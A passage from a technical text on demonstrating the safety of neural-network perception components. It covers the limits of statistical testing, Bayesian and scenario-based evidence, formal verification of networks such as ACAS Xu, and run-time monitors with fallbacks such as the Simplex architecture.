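When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the developers need about 3/p encounters without a miss for 95 per cent confidence.

| Claim at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free test | Time it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A valve fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 300 demands | 5 hours at one demand a minute |
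| A network misses the runway on fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 approaches | 300 days for ten aircraft making ten approaches a day |
| The shuttle's network misses fewer than 1 in 10⁸ encounters | 3 × 10⁸ encounters, or 3 × 10⁷ hours | 82 years for 100 shuttles running ten hours a day |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 342,000 years for one aircraft |

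Testing can show that a component meets a modest target, such as the one in 10,000 that Durand and colleagues set for their runway detector. Showing by testing that the shuttle meets its target would take until the 2100s.

The confidence level also means that good networks often fail the test. A network that exactly meets its target has a 5 per cent chance of passing. One that is twice as good has a 22 per cent chance, and one that is ten times as good has a 74 per cent chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a network must be almost 60 times as good as its target.

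A single miss in 3 × 10⁸ encounters raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/n to 4.74/n, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is above the target. The developers could plan a test that allows one miss, but it would need 474 million encounters and take 130 years. They have to choose this rule in advance, because extending the test only after seeing a miss raises the chance that a bad network passes.

### Why more testing hasn't solved the problem

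In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

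That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the developers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could support a claim about them. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level the shuttle's test would shrink to 19 years, but a network at the limit would have an even chance of passing.

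Two decades earlier, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the usual ways of shortening such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They worked at NASA on flight software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Testing many copies at once does not shorten the test enough, because at that rate the first failure among 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to appear.

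Engineers can also fix each bug they find and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

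Testing also cannot show that several separately written programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 10⁵ hours. Two independent programs would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true figure were once in 10⁷ hours, engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the reliability a thousandfold, and 100 years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

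Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough. The shuttle has only ten encounters an hour, but to test it this way, its developers would first need 300 million different recorded encounters and would have to establish the right answer for each one. If a computer can replay an encounter in a second, a hundred computers could then get through the recordings in five weeks.

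Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

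After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. The observer must already have watched it run for a billion hours without a failure to give it a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

The same approach shows how little a development process can prove. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, this is 9 in 10. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because projects differ. Nobody has yet used learning assurance to produce eight networks with a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁸.

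Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for. They deny that the 1993 paper set this limit at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, though people often cite it as having done so. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

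These arguments were about programs that people wrote, but they also apply to a trained network because they depend only on inputs and outputs. If the test would take too long, however, the shuttle's developers have no readable code to check instead.

### What the formula takes for granted

Even 82 years of testing would support the claim only if the encounters are independent and match those in service, the network stays the same, and the developers recognise every miss.

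Independence is the easiest condition to violate by accident. At 20 images a second, the test fleet collects 300 million images in just over four days, and a careless developer might count each image as a trial. But those four days contain only about 42,000 encounters, which support a miss rate of one in 14,000, about 7,000 times the target. Encounters can also repeat one another. If the shuttles pass the same 5,000 commuters 200 times each, they log a million encounters, but these may provide little more evidence than 5,000 would if the network always detects certain people and always misses others.

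Test conditions must match those in service because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, software is reliable only in relation to a particular environment. Suppose the network misses one encounter in a billion by day and one in ten million at night. If 5 per cent of the test encounters happen at night, its miss rate in testing is 6 × 10⁻⁹, which meets the target. If 30 per cent of encounters in service happen at night, its miss rate there is 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, about three times the target.

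It's also hard to create realistic conditions without putting people at risk. Developers can run the network in shadow mode, where it processes live camera images while a person drives, but its output doesn't control the car. This protects pedestrians, but a human driver may slow down earlier than the software would, so the images may differ slightly from those the network would receive in service.

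The network must also stay unchanged throughout the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. Retraining affects the whole network, so the developers have little reason to carry over the old results, and fixing faults therefore conflicts with accumulating evidence. If they retrain every three months, each version completes about 910,000 encounters, enough to support a miss rate of one in 300,000.

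Finally, the developers can count a miss only if they know that somebody was there. If their checks catch a fraction d of the misses, they need 3/(p × d) encounters instead of 3/p. Checks that catch half the misses double the 82 years to 164. The developers also need evidence for d, which is hard to get if a second network does the checking and misses the same people in dark coats. If the labels also wrongly mark a pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000, the full test produces about 3,000 false misses for people to investigate.

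### Simulation and importance sampling

A simulator can generate 300 million encounters without endangering anyone. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible since 1993. But they argue that other doubts become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer is correct.

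For the shuttle, the oracle is easy to provide, because the simulator's software sets every pedestrian's position. It is harder to show that the network misses simulated people as often as real ones. If the network misses about one person in 10,000, a million real encounters would include about 100 misses, and developers could use these to check that the miss rates on the street and in simulation agree. They would still have to assume that the agreement holds at one miss in a hundred million, where the misses may come from reflections or worn lenses that nobody modelled.

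Importance sampling makes better use of each test by choosing difficult encounters more often than they occur in service, then correcting for this. If f(x) is the probability of encounter x in service and g(x) its probability in the test, the estimated miss rate is:

p ≈ (1/n) × Σ miss(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Here miss(xᵢ) is 1 if the network misses the pedestrian in test i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 involves a person lying in the road, and the network misses one in 2,000 of these people. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per encounter, which is half the allowance. In ordinary driving, the developers would see about one such miss in 200 million encounters. If they test the network only on people lying in the road, they will see one in about 2,000 tests.

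This greatly reduces the testing needed, but only for half the allowance. To show that all other encounters together stay within the remaining 5 × 10⁻⁹, the developers would still need 600 million of them without a miss. Importance sampling makes a dangerous condition easier to test once somebody has identified it, but it doesn't rule out other dangerous conditions. The result also depends on f. If people lie in the road ten times as often as the developers assumed, these misses alone amount to five times the total allowance.

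### Performance by situation

Scenario-based testing organises the evidence by scenario. The developers estimate how often each scenario s occurs, fₛ, and how often the network fails in it, pₛ, then add up the products:

p = Σ fₛ × pₛ

Testers can then spend their effort on rare, difficult scenarios instead of repeatedly driving along the same dry street. But they have to show that the list of scenarios is complete, the frequencies are right, and encounters within a scenario are similar enough to count together. If each scenario must meet 10⁻⁸ separately, the shuttle's 480 combinations of operating conditions would require 480 tests of 300 million encounters each.

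*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way of tracking such evidence. It divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain, at night", and counts the component's successes and failures in each. After k successes in n trials, the estimated success rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods. An uncertainty score, 2/(n + 2), starts at 1 and falls as n grows. When it isn't clear which situation applies, the method divides the evidence between them. If the probability of rain is 80 per cent, a miss adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

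Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the true rates. They then trained a current object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and evaluated it on the 10,000 validation images. They treated every labelled person as a trial:

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty score |
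| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure barely reflects the poor result in fog, because 22 people hardly affect an average over 24,650. The overall estimate calculated from the separate situations was also 65.3 per cent, but its uncertainty score was 21 times as high. From the separate results, developers learn where the detector is weak and where they have too little data to tell. Many of the people it missed may be far away or mostly hidden, so a rate of 65 per cent doesn't mean that a car would hit a third of pedestrians.

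With only 22 people in fog, the true detection rate there could plausibly lie anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. Even this range assumes that the trials were independent, but several of those people may have been in the same photograph. When Herd and colleagues replaced their neutral starting assumption with a pessimistic or an optimistic one, the estimate for fog moved to 22 or 28 per cent, while the estimate for clear days barely changed. In another experiment, they assigned up to half of the clear-day evidence to the wrong situation. This made the detector look better in the difficult conditions, especially in fog, where there was little correctly assigned evidence to offset the error.

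Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the approach inherits several problems. It counts missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant one, and it may hide a cluster of failures within a situation, such as missed detections of people in dark clothing at night. It assumes that performance doesn't drift over time. It cannot account for conditions that nobody listed, and each extra condition multiplies the number of situations that need data. The estimated miss rates are also far above what the shuttle needs. The developers would need 100 million failure-free trials in a single situation to bring its estimated miss rate down to 10⁻⁸. CUBICS is more useful for deciding where to collect data or forbid operation than for demonstrating a very low failure rate.

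### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The calculations so far leave out what the developers knew before the test. An assessor who has reviewed the data, the training and the design may have good reason to expect a low failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that such expert judgement will inevitably remain part of safety cases, because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge.

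Conservative Bayesian inference uses this judgement and is designed to avoid overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly provide. In the conservative version, the assessor commits to only one or two statements about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with them.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the shuttle's network misses at most one encounter in a billion, ten times better than its target. The least favourable assumption is that the miss rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ if the assessor is right and just above 10⁻⁸ if the assessor is wrong, since this makes the two cases hardest to tell apart. Writing θ for the initial confidence, ε for 10⁻⁹ and p for 10⁻⁸, the confidence that the network meets its target after n encounters without a miss is at least:

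θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor's confidence starts at 90 per cent and reaches 95 per cent after 83 million encounters. The test now takes 23 years instead of 82, which is still too long. Three months of testing would raise confidence only to 90.1 per cent. If the assessor had been only 50 per cent sure at the start, the test would need 327 million encounters, slightly more than without any prior opinion.

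The results are more encouraging if assessors estimate the average probability of a miss in the next encounter, taking their doubts into account, rather than how sure they can be that the network meets its target. With the same 90 per cent starting confidence, the worst case for this average falls below 10⁻⁸ after about 4.4 million failure-free encounters, or 14 months. It falls this quickly because the possibility of a very unreliable network contributes most to the average, and tests soon rule out such a network. Whether the public should accept this average is debatable, because all the shuttles run the same network, and if the assessors' doubts are justified, the whole fleet exceeds the limit at once.

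Both results depend on the assessor's initial 90 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. That person must essentially believe the claim before the test begins. For the shuttle, the belief would have to come from learning assurance, which cannot yet support a figure of one in a billion. A single miss would also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because under the least favourable assumption the assessor's 90 per cent referred to a network that never misses, and the miss disproves that.

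### Generalisation bounds

Statistical learning theory offers another way to use existing evidence. Its generalisation bounds limit how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. In one of the simplest cases, the network makes no errors on n independent training examples. With confidence 1 − δ, its true error rate is then at most:

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n

H is the number of different networks that training could have produced. It appears in the formula because the more networks training can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by luck.

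If the developers fix a single network before looking at the data, H is 1 and ln H is 0. At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is 3/n, the formula for a failure-free test. If they try 20 networks on the same test set and keep one that makes no errors, H is 20 and the bound becomes 6/n, so they need twice as much test data to make the same claim.

For training data, the formula requires an impractical number of examples. A small network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, could take 2^32,000,000 different forms, so ln H is about 22 million. With a million training examples, the formula limits the error rate to 22, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reaching 10⁻⁸ would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ error-free examples. Researchers have derived tighter bounds by measuring how complex a trained network is instead of counting every form it could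 have taken, but EASA concedes that even these are often too loose for large networks.

According to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021), EASA and the AI company Daedalean carried out two studies, known as CoDANN, on design assurance for neural networks. EASA used the findings in its first proposed guidance for Level 1 applications. It then commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA listed "generalisation guarantee" as one of the project's three main topics, alongside representative data and robustness. The researchers tried promising methods on toy problems, then on complex aviation cases, and delivered their final report in May 2024.

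This work has helped define what applicants should examine, but it hasn't given them a standard calculation that settles whether a model generalises. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA called generalisation one of the topics central to making AI assurance practicable. It suggested that authorities ask each applicant how they verified it, but didn't prescribe a particular bound. For a large network, a separate test set remains the stronger evidence, because developers divide 3 by the number of examples, rather than dividing 22 million by it.

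## What mathematical proof can show about a network

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test checks one at a time. In formal verification, engineers describe a set of inputs and a property that the network's output must have for every input in the set. A program called a solver then searches the set for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

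Unlike a test result, a proof has no confidence level and doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. But it covers only the inputs in the set and only the property somebody wrote down.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, each giving a reading between 0 and 1. A tiny network takes the readings x₁ and x₂, passes them through two hidden units and adds the results:

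h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output y is how much the sensors disagree, so it can't exceed 1. Engineers want a solver to prove the weaker property that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2, which isn't enough to prove that it stays below 1.5. The bound is too loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, although they can't both be 1 at once.

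Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it always holds.

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLU units could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many units stay positive or stay at 0 throughout the input set and need no splitting. Solvers split the others only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound.

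Better bounds also reduce the number of splits. When the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The readings cancel, which proves the property without splitting. In larger networks the lines usually leave slack, so the best solvers combine them with branch and bound.

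### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The best-known use of these methods is on ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots or drones of an impending collision and advise them how to avoid it. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

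The table is too big for existing aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a version of the horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the scores. The version that most researchers study has 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters.

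Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues tested their solver on these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). The solver was the first of its type designed for neural networks and could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent, corrects them as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if necessary.

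Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. A typical one is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks never finished, and later solvers have found counterexamples to others, so Christensen and colleagues are too generous in crediting them with proving all ten. The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, still uses the properties, applying four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three solvers settled all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that the network is dangerous, because the property may have been too strict for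 that network, but engineers would have to investigate it.

This function is unusually well suited to proof. Its inputs are physical quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each one. It has only five inputs, so a solver can divide up the whole input space if necessary. The original table gives the right answer for every situation it lists, so the network has a complete specification.

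Ten properties use very little of that specification, so a network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in situations they don't cover.

### Combining the network with the table

To use the whole specification, engineers can compare the network with the table everywhere and keep the table's answer wherever the two might disagree. Damour and colleagues proposed this approach for ACAS Xu in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, they divided the input space into boxes whose edges were the table's grid values. For each box, they used solvers to check whether every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. If the solvers couldn't confirm this, they put the table entries for that box into a "safety net". In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't in it.

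In this design, loose bounds increase memory use but do not reduce safety, because an unproved box goes into the table. Damour and colleagues kept the problem manageable by fixing both aircraft's speeds and setting the time to closest approach to zero, which left 304,000 boxes. The networks agreed with the table in about 95 per cent of cases.

Christensen and colleagues studied a simpler safeguard in August 2026. They used two open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. After training the networks, they ran them on every point of the table's grid and stored the correct answer at each point where a network was wrong.

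| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and safety net together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.)

This is exhaustive testing, not formal verification, and it works only because there are finitely many grid points. Test data is usually kept separate from training data, but Christensen and colleagues used the same points for both because they wanted the networks to memorise the table and had no unseen cases to generalise to. They argue that the approach satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives however good the network is, because a worse network only requires a larger safety net. Instead of giving a loose statistical bound on generalisation, applicants could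 show that the combined system makes no errors at any grid point.

That guarantee applies only at the grid points. The system rounds every real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. The horizontal grid has steps of 9 degrees for angles and up to 8,000 feet for distance, so the rounding can be considerable. The solvers covered every point inside the boxes of Damour and colleagues, so those boxes don't have this gap.

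The memory saving is less impressive than it looks. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 gigabytes needed for a table-based ACAS X, but their simplified systems are much smaller. Storing the correct advisory at each grid point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks and safety net together take in either system. The vertical system's safety net is large because each stored point takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB.

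Compression would matter more for the real ACAS Xu, which the researchers estimate would need 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system. They haven't tried the method at that scale, and they describe their work as a demonstration on a simplified version. For example, their horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real one must handle 0 to 600 knots.

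The approach therefore applies where a trusted reference already gives the right answer for every input on a manageable grid. The network then saves memory but does nothing that engineers couldn't otherwise specify. The combined system is no safer than the table, because it reproduces any bad advice the table contains.

### Why a camera image is different

The shuttle's network has no such table because its input is an image, and nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a range for each pixel.

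Engineers can instead start from a photograph x whose correct answer they know and consider all images x′ that differ from it only slightly:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The property to prove, called local robustness, is that the network still reports the pedestrian in all these images. It is one of the partial specifications engineers can write for a detector. If it holds, neither a little sensor noise nor an attacker making equally small changes can make the pedestrian disappear from the network's output.

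But each proof covers only images almost identical to one photograph. If developers prove robustness around images from 42,000 encounters, their evidence still comes from only those encounters. They have not tested the network on a child in a dark coat who appears in none of them. Vidot and colleagues therefore say that robustness only partially demonstrates the intended function.

Realistic changes are also often larger than the noise in these proofs. Durand and colleagues point out that most methods based on pixel noise don't capture changes in brightness or scale. Brightness is fairly easy to add because a single number can describe how much lighter the whole image becomes, but movement is harder. One set of VNN-COMP problems involves checking whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. At 20 kilometres an hour, the shuttle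 travels that far in about two millionths of a second.

A more ambitious approach is to describe the images through a network that generates them. In another set of VNN-COMP problems, a generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Engineers can join the two into a single network with five inputs and try to prove that the estimate is always close to the true distance. This comes close to specifying "contains a vehicle 10 metres away". However, a proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a trained network that may leave out some real conditions, such as low sun.

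### How large a network solvers can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 included 3,373 questions in its main track, from ACAS Xu to image recognition. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. Its results varied widely from one type of problem to another:

| Problem | Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
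| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detector (simplified YOLOv2) | 8,112 inputs | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformer | Up to 76,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated images of vehicles | 0.5 to 68 million parameters, 5 inputs | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Durand and colleagues wrote in 2023 that formal solvers were slow and limited to small networks of simple design. The result for VGG-16 shows that this is no longer generally true, although it's based on only 18 questions, some of which allowed just a single pixel to change. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have a more complicated design and are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions about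 them unresolved.

The object detector is the network most similar to the shuttle's. In 66 of 72 cases, the solver proved that at least one of the detector's boxes would still identify the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. But the images measured only 52 by 52 pixels, and the solver's developers, who proposed these problems, had replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier.

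Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 84 per cent of images correctly, and the solver could prove robustness for 66 per cent. For changes of 8 steps, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. These are difficult research problems and not driving tasks, but even the more accurate network got about one image in six wrong, an error rate far higher than one miss in a hundred million encounters.

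### Errors in solvers and in arithmetic

A proof is only as reliable as the solver that produced it. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished solver with a known bug gave 955 such answers, the solver in fourth place gave 94 and the winner gave 1.

Wrong proofs are hard to detect. A solver called ACT reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers were true, while no other solver proved more than 123. ACT may have found a better method, or it may have been wrong, as it was on ten other questions. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample, and the selection of these problems had excluded those with easily found counterexamples. The competition also includes problems with hidden counterexamples to test for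 such errors. The organisers hope eventually to require solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the solver that came second in the competition, mostly by having the AI model Claude write the code over two months. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers in the competition, but an assessor would still find it hard to trust a safety proof from such a program without reviewing the code or checking the proof independently.

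Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the computer in the vehicle. Many solvers model the network with real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while computers usually use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

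This rarely matters if the network satisfies a property by a wide margin, but it can reverse a close result. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed small numerical tolerances, so one solver could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 they ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the same software. If a counterexample worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the solver received its points, but the counterexample couldn't overturn another solver's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results repeatable but doesn't settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

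Engineers can calculate the largest possible rounding error and prove that the property holds by a larger margin. Some solvers account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding can also affect safety nets, because two advisories with almost equal scores may swap ranks on different hardware. Developers should therefore repeat the check of every grid point on the aircraft's own computer.

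### Credit for proof in aviation

Aviation authorities already accept formal proof for conventional software. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use proof in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Applicants must also justify every assumption behind the proof and show that the mathematical statement expresses the actual requirement. They still have to run tests on the target computer, because a proof about a program can't rule out problems such as faulty hardware.

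Applicants can also use proof instead of measuring structural coverage, but only if they show that the proof fully covers every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the software contains no unintended functions. The table for ACAS Xu could support such an argument, because it specifies what the system should do in every situation on the grid. For the shuttle's conventional braking software, engineers could write a complete set of requirements and prove that the code meets it.

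The shuttle's network can't meet the condition about complete requirements. Its developers could claim credit for proving that small pixel changes to certain images don't affect its answers, if the solver is sound and the proof accounts for rounding. The proof wouldn't show that the network finds pedestrians in other images, so the developers would still need 300 million encounters to demonstrate the target miss rate.

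## Adding monitors and fallbacks around the component

Neither testing nor proof can yet show that the shuttle's network misses at most one pedestrian in a hundred million encounters. Engineers can instead try to build the shuttle so that a miss does no harm. They add a monitor that detects dangerous situations and a fallback, such as emergency braking, that then takes over. If both consist of conventional hardware and software, engineers can specify, review and test them under existing standards. The safety claim then depends on these parts, and the network only has to be good enough to make the shuttle useful.

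### The Simplex pattern

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the motto "simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. The design has an untrusted controller, which does the job well but which nobody can fully verify, a monitor, a switch, and a simple, verified fallback controller. Several times a second, it goes through these steps:

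1. The untrusted controller proposes a command, such as "continue at 20 km/h".
2. The monitor predicts where this command would take the vehicle, and whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the fallback, which brakes.
5. The untrusted controller regains control once the vehicle meets a release condition.

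This approach is generally called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) distinguishes unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition. A latched design suits the shuttle because a remote operator can decide when it moves again. Some newer systems alter the proposed command as little as safety requires, instead of switching to a fallback. This avoids abrupt changes but takes more computing power.

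The monitor doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it gets no harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also needn't verify the monitor again when they change the controller. The shuttle's developers could retrain the network and keep their evidence for the monitor, as long as the safety argument doesn't rely on the network. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance is not a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

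### Switching in time

A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states where no accident has happened from safe states, where the fallback can still prevent one. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the vehicle is still in a safe state.

For a vehicle that can brake, the condition is:

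d ≥ v × L + v² ÷ 2a

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, L the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. For the shuttle at 20 kilometres an hour, this gives the stopping distance of about 8 metres used in its requirements. Suppose the network misses someone standing in the shuttle's path, and the monitor switches to the fallback when the person is 6 metres away. The shuttle travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act and hits the person at about 12 kilometres an hour.

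The network also has until 8 metres to report the person, so a monitor that uses the same braking can't wait for that deadline to pass before it brakes. Braking twice as hard would stop the shuttle in about 5.4 metres and give the network almost half a second more, but it could throw standing passengers to the floor.

Engineers can turn the condition round to find the highest safe speed for a monitor that reliably detects obstacles at distance D:

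v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

The shuttle may travel at 20 kilometres an hour if the monitor is reliable up to a distance D of 8 metres, but only at 13 kilometres an hour if D is 4 metres. A weak monitor can therefore still support a strong safety claim if the vehicle is slow enough.

### ASTM F3269 and integrity levels

The standards organisation ASTM first published a standard practice for using this pattern in unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies to any "complex function", including ML, that developers haven't taken through accepted aviation processes such as DO-178C.

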